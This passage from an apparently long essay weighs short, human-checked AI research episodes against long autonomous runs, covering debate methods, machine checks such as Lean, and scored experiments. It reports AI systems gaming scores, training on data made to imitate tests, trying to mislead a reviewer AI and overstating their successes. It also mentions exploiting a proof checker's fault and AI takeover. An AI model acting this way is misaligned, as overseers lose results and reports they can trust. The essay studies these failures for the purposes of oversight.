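If the prover cannot find a stable argument, the method may reject a true claim. This is safer than accepting a false one, but it loses sound research. The estimator's work also limits how finely the prover can split a claim, because the proven bound contains a factor of 8 for every subclaim. For two subclaims the combined factor is 64, and for twelve it is about 69 billion. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier definition of stability.

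Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) explain in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a shorter account of the method, that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent evidence supports the claim. They leave open whether a person given three pieces of evidence could tell if the pieces were independent. The method's reply to obfuscated arguments may therefore depend on judging independence, the same judgement that makes aggregation difficult. In the discussion below that account, Barnes praised the theory but wrote that it does not solve the original examples. The aim in those examples was to tell honest long arguments from dishonest ones, and a method that rejects both does not achieve it.

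The first attempt to train AIs this way failed. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models on reading-comprehension questions, and the models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative play. These models had only about a billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have, so the result is weak evidence of what stronger models could learn.

### Pieces that do not fit

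More ordinary failures occur when two pieces rest on different assumptions. One episode may report an error rate as 0.3 and the next may read it as 0.3 percent. In the honesty experiment, the fifth episode searches the training examples for overlap with the tests chosen in the first. The eleventh adds a new test, and although both episodes did what their briefs asked, nobody has searched the training examples for overlap with it.

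The clearest measurements come from software. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives an example in which one AI makes a program keep a temporary copy of each price it looks up, and another adds a way to update many prices in the database at once. Each change works alone, but when both are in place, the program still gives a price as 100 after an update has changed it to 80 in the database.

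On tasks that Xia and colleagues built to make separately written changes clash, the combined changes failed in 105 of 108 runs. On pairs of real changes that developers had already reviewed and accepted, only one of 834 runs showed a clash. The first result shows that AIs working separately rarely avoid a clash when the task is designed to cause one. The second rate may be low because the developers had already made their changes compatible, so the rate in unreviewed work could be anywhere between the two.

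A short message describing the other change fixed 82 percent of the failed tasks. Xia and colleagues generated these messages from changes they had scripted, so the messages were complete and accurate, which a hurried researcher's brief may not be. Still, stating the units, data split and definitions in every brief takes little effort.

Some clashes are easy to notice. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) examined a class of failures among AIs working in parallel. In 58 percent of these failures, each half of the work passed its own tests, but no combination of the halves passed the joint tests. The software that merges changes reported a conflict in 98 percent of those cases. A researcher who puts two incompatible definitions into one paragraph gets no such warning.

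An *end-to-end test* runs the whole joined procedure on a case where the group already knows the answer. For the honesty experiment, the group could make the untrained model decline a third of the questions at random. This should not count as a gain in honesty, but the procedure would show false statements falling by a third, which would expose the fault in the group's conclusion. AIs often omit such tests. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) reports that 75.3 percent of failed runs skipped a relevant test of what the user would actually do, or tested a stand-in instead. The figure covers only failures, so successful runs may have skipped such tests too.

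Groups also need to repeat old checks, because later work can break earlier work. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten coding AIs chains of 20 requests. Each request began in a fresh session on the code left by the previous one, and nobody told the AI whether that code was right. In 23 to 43 percent of attempts, depending on the model, a later request broke a test that had previously passed.

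On average, 51 percent of the chains ended with every test passing. That isn't alarming by itself, since 20 independent requests with a 95 percent success rate would all succeed only 36 percent of the time. The stronger evidence is that requests failed about twice as often when they started from broken code. When the earlier work had passed its tests, the AI's own code was nearly as good a base as the human developers' code. These results support checking between episodes if the checks are good, but AIs that reviewed finished code judged it correctly only 53 percent of the time.

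A second reviewer who approved none of the pieces and sees only the joined result can catch other mistakes. For example, this reviewer is more likely to ask what baseline the fall of a third is measured against. But the AI auditor that Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah tested did little better than guessing when it had only the final paper. The second reviewer should therefore write down any doubts first and then get access to the files. This review adds to the human hours that joining takes.

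### What a long run avoids and what it hides

A single long run avoids some of these mismatches. An AI that chose the units and still remembers them doesn't need a brief that states them, and it can test the whole as soon as the parts exist. But long runs often also divide the work. In one case from *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026), the main AI gave related parts of a program to several helper AIs. One helper's code returned file permissions as a whole number, while another's tests expected text such as "755". The first joint test produced nine failures, and the main AI had to reconcile the parts. In another case, the main AI checked the combined program's output but ignored its error messages, although it knew the program handled errors differently from the original.

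The nine failures were found because a program could test for them. A long run has no similar check for a bad measurement. All thirty rounds of the honesty experiment use the same tests, and the AI keeps whichever version scores best on them, so a flaw in the tests also affects which version it keeps. But the group receives only one finding from the run, so nobody is likely to count the rounds as thirty separate findings.

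Joining the parts still takes judgement, whether or not a person sees it happen. When the work is split into short episodes, a researcher has to write a brief for the conclusion and can ask then whether fewer false statements amount to more honesty. When the AI does the work in one long run, it decides this somewhere among several thousand actions, and the group may read the result without noticing that the AI made that judgement.

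## Long runs whose results a machine can check

Short episodes make checking easier because a reviewer has less to read at a time. For some results, though, a program can do the checking and nobody has to read the work. Such a *machine check* can verify a proof, run a test suite or score the result on held-out data, meaning data the AI never saw. If the program reliably distinguishes right results from wrong ones, it hardly matters to a reviewer whether the AI worked for an hour or two weeks.

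### Finding a result and confirming it

Filling in a sudoku may take an hour, but anyone can confirm in a minute that each row, column and box contains every digit once, however many wrong turns the solver took. Similarly, an AI can try thousands of things, and the checking program has to check only what the AI submits.

People still have some work to do. Someone has to verify that the program checks the right thing, and someone has to interpret each result that passes. Roughly,

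human checking time = V + a × m

Here V is the time to verify the check itself, m is the number of results that pass, and a is the time to interpret one of them. The formula does not include the number of steps in the run. The honesty experiment had thirty rounds of trial and revision. At the 20 minutes of fixed time per round assumed earlier, a person who checked every round would spend ten hours before reading anything. If a reviewer instead spent three hours verifying the honesty tests and the scoring program, then 20 minutes on the one version the AI returns, the total would be three hours and 20 minutes, and it would be the same for three hundred rounds.

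Machine checks can also run inside a long run. Under the checkpoint law, with the error rate of 4.9 percent per step used earlier, a check that takes a hundredth as much work as a step should follow every step. The AI can then return to its last good version without waiting for anyone, so a long run gets the frequent checks that short episodes were meant to provide.

What people must verify depends on the kind of check:

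| Machine check | What the program confirms | What a person must still verify |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Each step follows by the rules of logic | The formal statement says what was meant, and the proof adds no assumptions |
| Test suite | The code gives the expected output on chosen cases | The cases cover what matters, and others can build on the code |
| Held-out score | The result holds on data the AI never saw | The data measure the right thing, and none of them leaked |

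### What a proof checker leaves to people

Mathematics has the strongest machine checks. In Lean, the proof checker most popular with mathematicians, an author writes both the theorem and its proof as code. *Lecture 14* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describes how a small trusted program, the *kernel*, checks proofs from untrusted sources. The kernel rejects a proof with a gap, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

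Translating an ordinary proof into such code, or *formalising* it, used to be very slow. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour and 500,000 lines. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a column on mathematics and AI, Anthropic's AI agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in September 2026. They wrote some 13 million lines, and by November they could do it in 30 hours. Reading the code at one line every two seconds would take a person more than three working years.

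Confirming the proof took a large computer. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, reports that Anthropic asked its author to look at the code. The author first isolated the code, because AI-written code could in theory delete files, and then ran out of memory. The check succeeded only on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

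A person must still confirm that the formal statement is the intended one. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Xena gives a short Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This error is harmless, since no proof of a false statement will pass. It would be worse if an author wrote a condition that no number can meet, because the theorem would then be true only because it applied to no numbers, and an AI could prove it in a line.

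The time this takes depends on the definitions behind the statement and hardly at all on the length of the proof. Fermat's theorem needs few definitions. The classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the building blocks of symmetry, needs many more. When the start-up Axiom had its AI formalise the proof, the statement relied on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post reports that its author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all of these carefully, and it describes the existence of the proof as by far the best evidence that the statement is right. That makes sense, because a mistaken definition would probably have made the theorem false and so impossible to prove.

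noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists two smaller gaps. An author can add an assumption as an extra axiom, or leave a step unproved under the placeholder "sorry", and Lean still accepts everything built on that step. One command shows which axioms a theorem uses.

The checker itself can also be wrong. In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed a fault that, according to the release notes (Lean, 2026), could make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, including a false one. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar had published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about sequences of whole numbers, that exploited the fault. The developers produced a fix an hour after receiving a report. Such faults seem to be rare, and an independent checker did not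 share this one, but an AI could look for faults in both.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematics problems, written by an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, so most of these runs were probably much shorter than the Fermat project. The number of manuscripts made them difficult for people to check. By Xena's count, about 45 percent of the papers came with some Lean code, while Quanta Magazine reports that about a third of the results had formal proofs.

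OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after releasing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three had Lean code. A proof checker would very likely have caught the mistake, because a step that relies on the wrong sign no longer follows from the one before. But the withdrawal is weak evidence that the formalised papers are more reliable. A single error affected all three papers, and since more than half of the manuscripts had no code, that error was more likely than not to occur in papers without code even if formalisation made no difference.

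The papers with code also need checking, and in many cases nobody has yet done it systematically. Xena recommends checking first whether the Lean statement matches the one in the paper, and then whether the code compiles. Of 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 fail the first check because the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers concerns Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960. Its code proves Corollary 5.4, an impressive but lesser result. OpenAI never claimed more, but a reader who saw only that the paper "has Lean code" could easily assume that the code proves the main theorem.

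Specialists have to read the proofs in the other papers. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), which marks the computer science results that have Lean code, repeats OpenAI's warning that some unformalised results "could have issues". A commentator quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on Mastodon found most of the papers hard to read even for experts, and expected that people would eventually understand the proofs and repair them where necessary, but slowly. OpenAI has promised to add more formalisations as it obtains them.

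Faster formalisation may not settle the matter. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome the technology but warn that formalising everything as quickly as possible could do lasting damage if done badly. Quanta Magazine reports that Meta's attempt in May to formalise 26 textbooks was full of errors. An unread definition in a library that thousands of later proofs use is a good example of what Celik and Al-Hashimi call verification debt.

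### Experiments that end in a score

Most AI research ends in a measurement, which is less conclusive than a proof. Chen and colleagues, whose AI researchers worked for up to 48 hours on one fault at a time, tested how far a score can replace a person's judgement. They chose ten faults that public tests already measure, among them deception, flattery and obeying harmful requests in disguise. For each fault, the AIs tried to improve a small model on three to five tests at once. The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

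share closed = (score − starting score) / (1 − starting score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed 75 percent of the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of these percentages, which is lower when progress is uneven. A method that closed 90, 80 and 10 percent of the gap on three tests would have an ordinary average of 60 percent but a geometric mean of only 42 percent. A method was disqualified if it fixed the fault by making the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

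The best methods closed from 26 percent of the gap, for flattery, to 96 percent, for exploiting loopholes in a task. Chen and colleagues then looked for signs that the AIs had merely learned to pass the tests. On a further test that the AIs never saw, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten faults. Selected methods also improved models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In conversations with Petri, an automated auditor that tries to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better for almost every fault and length of conversation. But when the AIs optimised for a single test, the improvement did not carry over.

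Audits of this kind matter more as runs get longer, because a longer run gives more chances for a method to score well by luck. Suppose 150 methods are equally good, and random noise shifts each score by a standard deviation of two points. The best score will then be about five points too high on average. A fresh test of the winner removes this bias only if that test wasn't used to choose the winner. Chen and colleagues used the hidden test to choose which leading methods to examine further, so they treat Petri, which they didn't use for selection, as the real test.

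Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the ten faults. The AIs' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues do not regard this as a direct contest, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the AIs' score was the best of roughly 150. The researchers were in this respect much like an AI confined to a single episode, so the result is better evidence of the value of repeated feedback than of who has better ideas. Starting the AIs from a human idea made no clear difference.

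The AIs also tried to game the score. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4 percent, as cheating. In 26 cases the AI resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping noise would raise its score. In ten it built training data that imitated the tests, and in eight it tried to mislead the AI that reviewed its proposals (some cases fell into more than one category). Only resubmission ever worked, when one lucky repeat of an already effective method reached the top three for its fault. None of the flagged methods became a reported result.

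These results are good evidence that people need not supervise every attempt when the fault is well defined and several independent tests measure it, but weaker evidence about behaviour in real use. In the earlier Anthropic experiment, a method that scored very well brought no significant improvement in production training, which shows that a result can pass every available machine check and still bring little benefit in practice.

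### Tests that pass code nobody wants

Software test suites are widely used and take few resources to run, but they can miss many problems. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three open-source projects without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. Of these changes, 265 had passed the projects' automated tests.

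Maintainers disagree with one another, so they also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68 percent of these. Even after an adjustment for that strictness, they would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some objections concerned style or project conventions, which even a correct change can violate. Others were that the change broke other code or did not solve the problem. Among 27 problems where an AI's change had failed the tests, the maintainers found only one where the tests had rejected a valid solution.

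Shorter episodes would not have prevented this, because the tests did not cover everything the maintainers cared about. The tasks were already small, and the accepted human solutions changed about 17 lines on average. The remedy is a better test or a person who reads the code, and reading 17 lines is quick.

The AI models in the comparison date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and each had one attempt and could not respond to comments. Today's models would probably do better, particularly on style, if told what the maintainers wanted. But the gap between passing a test and being useful comes from the test, so better models will not necessarily close it, and models that are better at passing tests may even widen it.

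### AI reviewers

When no test covers what matters, a group can have another AI review the work. This counts as a machine check because no person carries it out, but its result is a judgement, much like a human reviewer's, and can be wrong in similar ways.

AI reviewers now find real mistakes that people have missed. *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI flagged mistakes in five, including one of Castillo-Ramirez's own papers, and all five were real. The trial was informal and cannot show how many mistakes the AI missed. Quanta Magazine reports that Axiom's formalisation of the classification of finite simple groups found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. The AI had to turn every argument into code that Lean would accept, so it could not skip over gaps in the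 reasoning.

Results from controlled tests are more mixed. Yang and colleagues' best AI reviewer caught most faults but missed more than a fifth. So did Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah's auditor when it had the code and logs. A group could use either to decide where a person should look first, but neither is reliable enough to accept work on its own.

An AI reviewer may also share the author's blind spots. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the methods, approved the code before each run, and confirmed the suspected cheating afterwards, so the 2.4 percent is the share of methods in which it recognised its own cheating. A model that doesn't recognise a shortcut as a problem may both take it and approve it. Using another company's model as the reviewer would help somewhat, although models from different companies also make some of the same errors.

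A person can roughly estimate how much cheating the monitor missed by reading a random sample of the 1,562 methods it did not flag. If 3 percent of them, or about 47, involved cheating, a sample of 100 would still contain none about one time in twenty, so finding none would not rule out that many missed cases. Chen and colleagues made such reading easier by having each AI write a short paper on its method before training began. The system froze the paper at that point, so the AI could not adjust its explanation to fit the result.

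Chen and colleagues also point out that their AIs were not trying hard to avoid detection. An AI that did try could manipulate the evaluation or tamper with the scoring, and a reviewer with the same weaknesses might not notice.

### Where short episodes lose their advantage

In 2025 Carlsmith divided alignment research into experiments, formal methods and conceptual argument, based on how people can evaluate each. Short episodes are much more valuable for some of these than for others.

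Easier checking makes up for the smallest share of lost output in formal methods. Once a person has confirmed the statement and its definitions, a proof that took two weeks is as easy to accept as one that took ten minutes. Splitting the search for a proof into short episodes would reduce output and save almost no checking. The same is true of other tasks with an answer that a program can confirm, such as finding an input that makes software crash. It makes sense to end an episode when the statement is ready for review, and to let the search for a proof run on from there.

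For experiments, the advantage of short runs depends on the score. It shrinks when several independent tests measure the outcome, the AI cannot see the held-out data, and a good score is close to what the group really wants. Chen and colleagues' ten faults meet the first two conditions and perhaps the third. The advantage remains large when a single test stands in for a vague goal, because a long run gives the AI more opportunities to find ways to pass the test without meeting the goal. Software falls in between. An AI can safely spend a long time making a program faster if thorough tests confirm that the program's output stays the same, but a person still has to judge whether others can maintain the design.

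No program can check a conceptual argument, such as one for the claim that a model with a certain kind of goal would hide that goal, or that declining to answer counts as honesty. An AI reviewer can point out gaps in the reasoning, but the group would have to trust its judgement on questions where competent people disagree. For such arguments, the case for short episodes is as strong as before, at least where the argument can be split into steps that a person can judge.

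Most projects contain more than one of these kinds of work. In the honesty experiment, the group could check the definition and the tests on Monday, keep the fresh honesty test where the AI cannot reach it, and let the AI write examples, train and revise for three days. A person would then score the best version on the fresh test and decide what the score means. This plan needs two or three human checks instead of twelve and keeps the thirty rounds of revision. It loses some of the protection against scheming, because a score on the finished model doesn't show what else the AI did during those three days.

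## Research that short episodes cannot do

Splitting a long piece of research into episodes can reduce a group's output in three ways. The research may take longer, because the AI waits for a person between episodes. It may take more work, because the AI has to rebuild in each episode knowledge it had in the last one. Or it may be impossible to do in episodes, because it produces nothing along the way that a person could sensibly accept or reject. Easier checking can at least partly make up for the delay and rebuilding, but not for the loss of such *indivisible work*, which has nothing to check until the end.

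### Delay and rebuilding

The main problem for the thirty rounds of the honesty experiment is delay. Each round takes about two and a half hours and ends in a score, so a person could approve every one. If the reviewer keeps office hours and spends an hour on each round, the AI finishes two rounds during the day and one overnight, and the three-day experiment takes two working weeks. The thirty hours of reviewing reduce net output, but the waiting doesn't, because the reviewer can do other work in the meantime. The delay may still matter a great deal to a group with a deadline.

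Rebuilding context takes the AI time, and it also takes a person time if the brief needs to be long. In *T1* (2026), a report on training AI agents to work through a computer's command line, a faulty setting caused 98.3 percent of attempts at a full summary to fail. The agents had to continue from a short fragment of their history, so they repeated finished work, and the average number of turns per task rose from 22 to 30. In a smaller example from *Pack Light, CarryOn* (2026), an agent had matched a list of prizes to their prices and made a plan. When the researchers hid its earlier records, it went back to check the prices, extracting the same PDF again and reopening the catalogue.

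A good handover avoids much of this. In *Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents*, Zheng, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a short statement of where the work stood and stored the evidence behind it separately. On 150 programming tasks, letting the agent look up that evidence raised its success rate from 80.0 to 86.9 percent, with almost no change in time or the amount of text it processed. A researcher could do the same by keeping the brief short and attaching the accepted files.

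### Whether the work can be cut

To identify indivisible work, it helps to ask whether someone can write down the state of the work at the proposed cut briefly enough for a fresh copy of the AI to continue, and whether a reviewer can tell if that state is progress. If the answer to both is yes, the cut causes only delay and rebuilding. If a reviewer can't tell but approves the next episode anyway, the group is in effect doing one long run with pauses.

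A replication, which repeats a published study, passes easily because the group can check the rebuilt dataset, the baseline and the final result against the original paper's numbers. A hyperparameter search, which tries many values for settings such as how fast a model learns, also passes because its state is a table of settings and scores. The group may not even need episodes for the search, because an ordinary program can choose the settings by a fixed rule. The limit allows such a program, as it allows an overnight training job.

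Rebuilding a large program is harder to split into short episodes, even though the files hold most of the state and tests show how much of the program works. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, points out that an AI rebuilding a program without its source code has to design a structure for the whole program and can't just translate it piece by piece. A reviewer can approve that structure on the first day, but a flaw in it may not show until most of the tests pass and the last few features won't fit.

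A long proof search may or may not produce partial results that can be checked. If it produces lemmas, which are smaller results on the way to a theorem, the AI can list them on a page and a proof checker can confirm them. It is harder to tell whether a lemma brings the theorem any closer. A search for a counterexample may produce only failures until it succeeds. A list of those failures is useful to the next episode, but a reviewer can't tell from it whether the search is nearly finished or hopeless.

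An open-ended study of a model's internals is the most doubtful of the five. Suppose an AI spends a week looking inside a language model for what makes it flatter people. After two days it has some odd patterns and a few weak guesses. It could probably write these down, but an expert might not know which of them matter. Deciding what to look at is the part that cannot be split up. Once there is a definite guess, the rest is easy to split into short episodes, because the AI can switch off one component in a single episode and measure whether the flattery stops.

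*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, a forum post, rates ten areas of AI research on the length of their smallest useful tasks and on how clearly researchers can tell success from failure. Ratings run from 1 to 10, and higher means easier to automate. Interpretability, the study of models' internals, gets 7.62 for task length but only 3.88 for feedback. Alignment theory gets 2.12 and 1.38, the lowest of the ten on both. These ratings are rough. They average the author's judgements, made after about a week of work, with ratings from AI models. They suggest that in interpretability, at least, the main obstacle to short episodes is the difficulty of recognising progress.

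### What long runs now achieve

In April 2026 METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, announced evidence that AI could already do some coding tasks that take people weeks (Rein, 2026, *MirrorCode*). METR developed the tests with Epoch AI, whose *MirrorCode* describes the task. The AI must rebuild an existing program without access to the internet or the original source code. It can run the original, read its documentation and try its own version on some of the tests. The rebuilt program must then give exactly the same output as the original on all the tests, about a third of which the AI never saw.

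Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. Even the best versions failed one of the 2,001 tests, so strictly speaking they didn't solve the task. On one of the largest programs, an AI worked for 19 days without human help, at a cost of $2,600.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 led in June with a score of 56 percent. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30 percent. It also reports that failed attempts typically still passed at least 90 percent of the tests, and that no model had solved the largest tasks. The models may have seen the original programs in training. Epoch AI doubts that this explains most of the results, because models rebuilt several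 programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on some they had apparently memorised.

None of these accounts describes the same rebuilds with a person approving each piece. But the long runs were not fully continuous, since the AI carried on from a summary whenever its context window filled up. It could also test its code at any time. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents, says that a task can need a great many steps and still run with a short context, at some risk of mistakes. If an AI can finish a rebuild from its files and a summary, the state of the work can evidently be written down, and the tests give a reviewer at least a rough measure of progress.

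Frequent approval could still use up most of the benefit. With one-hour episodes, the gotree rebuild would need 14 checks. At the 20 minutes of fixed time per check assumed earlier, those would take a person less than five hours. The 19-day run would need 456 checks, or 152 hours, which is about four working weeks of opening and closing reviews before reading any code.

People already build some large software through bounded requests. In *ViBench 2.0*, Catasta (2026) had AIs build 17 web products through 241 successive feature requests and judged each product only when it was finished. The three strongest models passed up to 98 percent of the test plans, but at most 65 percent of builds passed every plan. Checks between requests might have caught some of the small faults that spoiled a third of the products. Models are also getting better at building working products without such checks.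 Over three releases of one model family, the share of publicly released products that worked completely on the first attempt rose from 3 to 53 percent.

### The same task, whole and in pieces

A few experiments from 2026 gave AI systems the same task both whole and in pieces, and the systems mostly did better in pieces. *ResearchFlow-Eval* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a published study on decoding movement from brain recordings. In the whole version, an AI had 72 hours to take the project from a literature review to a finished paper, building on its own earlier work. In the staged version, the AI did each of seven stages in a fresh workspace, starting from the published study's outputs from the earlier stages. All three systems that did both versions scored higher on the staged one, by 21.3, 16.7 and 12.2 points out of 100.

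The gain from splitting the project into stages is probably larger than real checks would bring. The staged version replaced every earlier stage with a correct one, whereas a reviewer can send a bad plan back. The scoring also followed the published study, which favours an AI that starts from that study's own plan. The stage in which the AI ran the experiments could last 48 hours, so not all the episodes were short. Using a newer model raised the score about as much as splitting the project did. With the same software around it, GPT-5.5 scored 45.0 on the whole project and about 66 in stages, while GPT-6 Astra scored 70.6 on the whole project.

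*LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a setup closer to the proposed episodes. One copy of a model chose the next subtask, a fresh copy carried it out, and another inspected the result without being able to change it. Only the inspected record carried over. On 114 computer tasks, the model Qwen 3.7-Plus completed 80.7 percent this way and 51.8 percent in a single growing session. On a set of command-line tasks, the figures were 77.2 and 69.7 percent. The test combined fresh starts with inspections, so it is unclear how much each contributed. It also included no checking by people.

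In *AutoResearchClaw*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested a system that takes a research idea through 23 stages to a finished paper. They ran it on ten topics with different amounts of human involvement and counted a paper as accepted if it scored at least 5 out of 10. The system produced two accepted papers on its own, five when a person approved every stage, and seven when a person worked alongside it at six chosen points.

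Giving real help at a few important points worked better than approving everything, which in turn worked better than approving nothing. On one topic, the system compared eight ways of testing a model on small samples, and all eight returned a bias of zero. The numbers were genuine, so the automatic check for invented results passed them. With human guidance, the system checked whether the methods gave different results, and the paper then had something to compare. The person had contributed a research idea there, not just a check. The study covered only ten topics, and its main results count interventions rather than hours, so they can't show which arrangement gave the highest net output.

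These results agree with Zhao and colleagues' mathematics chains, where checked steps did better than a single call. But every task in these comparisons came with ready-made stages or could be divided into subtasks that an AI could inspect. The results are good evidence that dividing such work does little harm and often helps, but we can learn almost nothing from them about work that lacks such stages. Anthropic's experience that its AIs made much less progress when they had to follow a fixed sequence is still the best evidence that dividing work can do harm.

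### A counterexample from 46 conversations

A recent mathematical result shows how far separate conversations can get on a problem that looks indivisible. AdaBoost combines many simple rules into one accurate classifier. After each round, it gives more weight to the training examples that the latest rule got wrong. In 2012 three researchers asked whether these weights always settle into a repeating cycle. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (Wang, 2026) gives a set of 2,500 examples for which they never settle. The construction joins two small systems that take turns being updated. Each approaches a cycle at its own rate, and the relation between the two rates prevents the pattern of turns from ever repeating.

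GPT-5.4 Pro did most of the technical work, in separate conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 read the accumulated attempts, each time in a fresh conversation, then summarized what they had established and suggested what to try next. People chose which suggestions to follow and copied text between the models. In the first four summaries, Claude recommended simpler special cases, but work on these made no progress. In the fifth, it suggested either building a counterexample from two systems with incompatible rates or proving that such rates could not occur. GPT-5.4 Pro constructed the counterexample after it was given the first option and told to disprove the conjecture.

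Wang reports GPT-5.4 Pro's time by activity:

| Activity | Conversations | Prompts | Model's response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration and failed attempts | 15 | 45 | 18 h 53 min |
| Construction and refinement | 20 | 67 | 32 h 41 min |
| Verification | 11 | 21 | 12 h 30 min |
| Total | 46 | 133 | 64 h 5 min |

These hours measure the model's response time, not human work. The average response took 29 minutes, and the longest about two hours. The models reached the construction after roughly two weeks, but verification went on for more than a month afterwards. Wang writes that reviewing the argument took longer than producing it with the models, mainly because their presentation had gaps and ambiguities, and calls the review "extremely tedious". The review was still far less work than finding the proof unaided. In Wang's view, working with the models mostly shifts human effort from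 generating arguments to verifying them.

The separate conversations helped the search. In long conversations, GPT-5.4 Pro tended to stick with a direction it had started on, while the fresh copies of Claude recommended a change much more readily. The people involved also didn't need to judge progress reliably at every break between conversations. Four summaries led in the wrong direction, but each mistake wasted only a few attempts.

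Splitting the work into short conversations did not make the final proof easy to review, because the reviewer still had to follow the whole long and intricate argument. Wang expects that an automated system with a memory shared between the two models would have saved much of the copying and might have worked better. The case is a single success with no comparison, and nobody knows how many similar efforts failed.

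### How large the lost share might be

The case for a large loss is that sustained search finds things no planned sequence would. For example, Chen and colleagues' AIs beat the best human ideas through repeated scored attempts, and having a person approve each attempt would have taken far more human time. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists other achievements from pre-release testing, including software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible and results on two open problems in black hole physics. It describes the models as helping Anthropic's engineers with the migrations, so it is unclear how often a person stepped in. The rapid rise in MirrorCode scores also suggests that the loss grows as AIs become able to finish longer tasks.

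However, most research already passes through short units that a colleague can review, such as a plan, a script, a table of results or a lemma. Carlsmith's list of short research tasks relies on this, and the AdaBoost proof shows that it can hold even for a problem that had been open for more than a decade. A commenter on the forum post argues that many areas of alignment research could still work with tasks of minutes or hours when research on making AIs more capable needs much longer ones. To find out whether an AI is good at week-long tasks, someone has to run it for weeks. Nobody can run the natural test of whether an AI is safe, which is to let it gain enough power to take over and see what it does, so safety researchers already rely on substitutes, many of them short. The post's own ratings don't support a difference, though, since the five safety areas average 5.5 for task length and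 the five capabilities areas average 5.6.

Some evidence also suggests that long runs gain less from persistence than one might expect. In Jiang and colleagues' study, repeated attempts rarely turned a failed claim into a successful one. GPT-5.6 Sol improved its main score from 0.49 to 0.54 over six attempts but still missed the target. In one run, GPT-6 Astra reported success on eight of the ten required claims, but only four met their criteria. The July issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a complex board game in which AIs struggled to learn from experience. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that, on less tidy work, none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. A group that forbids long runs on such tasks gives up less than coding test scores would suggest.

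A long run is valuable only if someone can judge its results. If a study of a model's internals produces a week of notes and a conclusion that no expert can evaluate, the group would lose little usable research by forbidding it. Ding and colleagues find that, across automated research, AIs often produce a result before the field has a reliable way to judge it. The useful research lost to a limit on episode length is therefore work whose intermediate steps are hard to follow but whose result can be judged, such as a search for a counterexample or a vague hunch that leads to a testable prediction. Much of that work ends in something a machine can check, so a group willing to accept the risk could exempt it from the limit.

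None of these studies estimates what share of research is indivisible. A group could make its own estimate by reviewing last year's projects and marking where a person could have approved an intermediate result. This estimate would probably be too low, because the projects were done by people, who already divide their work into pieces they can explain to one another.

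## Gains and losses on one scale

A limit on episode length saves hours of checking, adds hours of briefing, changes how many mistakes get through and rules out some research altogether. A group can compare these effects only in a common unit, and net output per hour of human work provides one:

W = (1 − q − qD) / (b + v)

For each result the group accepts, people spend b hours briefing the AI and piecing its work together, and v hours checking. A share q of the accepted results is wrong. D is the harm a wrong result does, measured in right results. It is 0 if the wrong result is useless but harmless, and 1 if it cancels out one right result. If q is 10 percent and D is 1, 100 accepted results include 90 right ones and 10 wrong ones that cancel out 10 of the right ones, for a net of 80.

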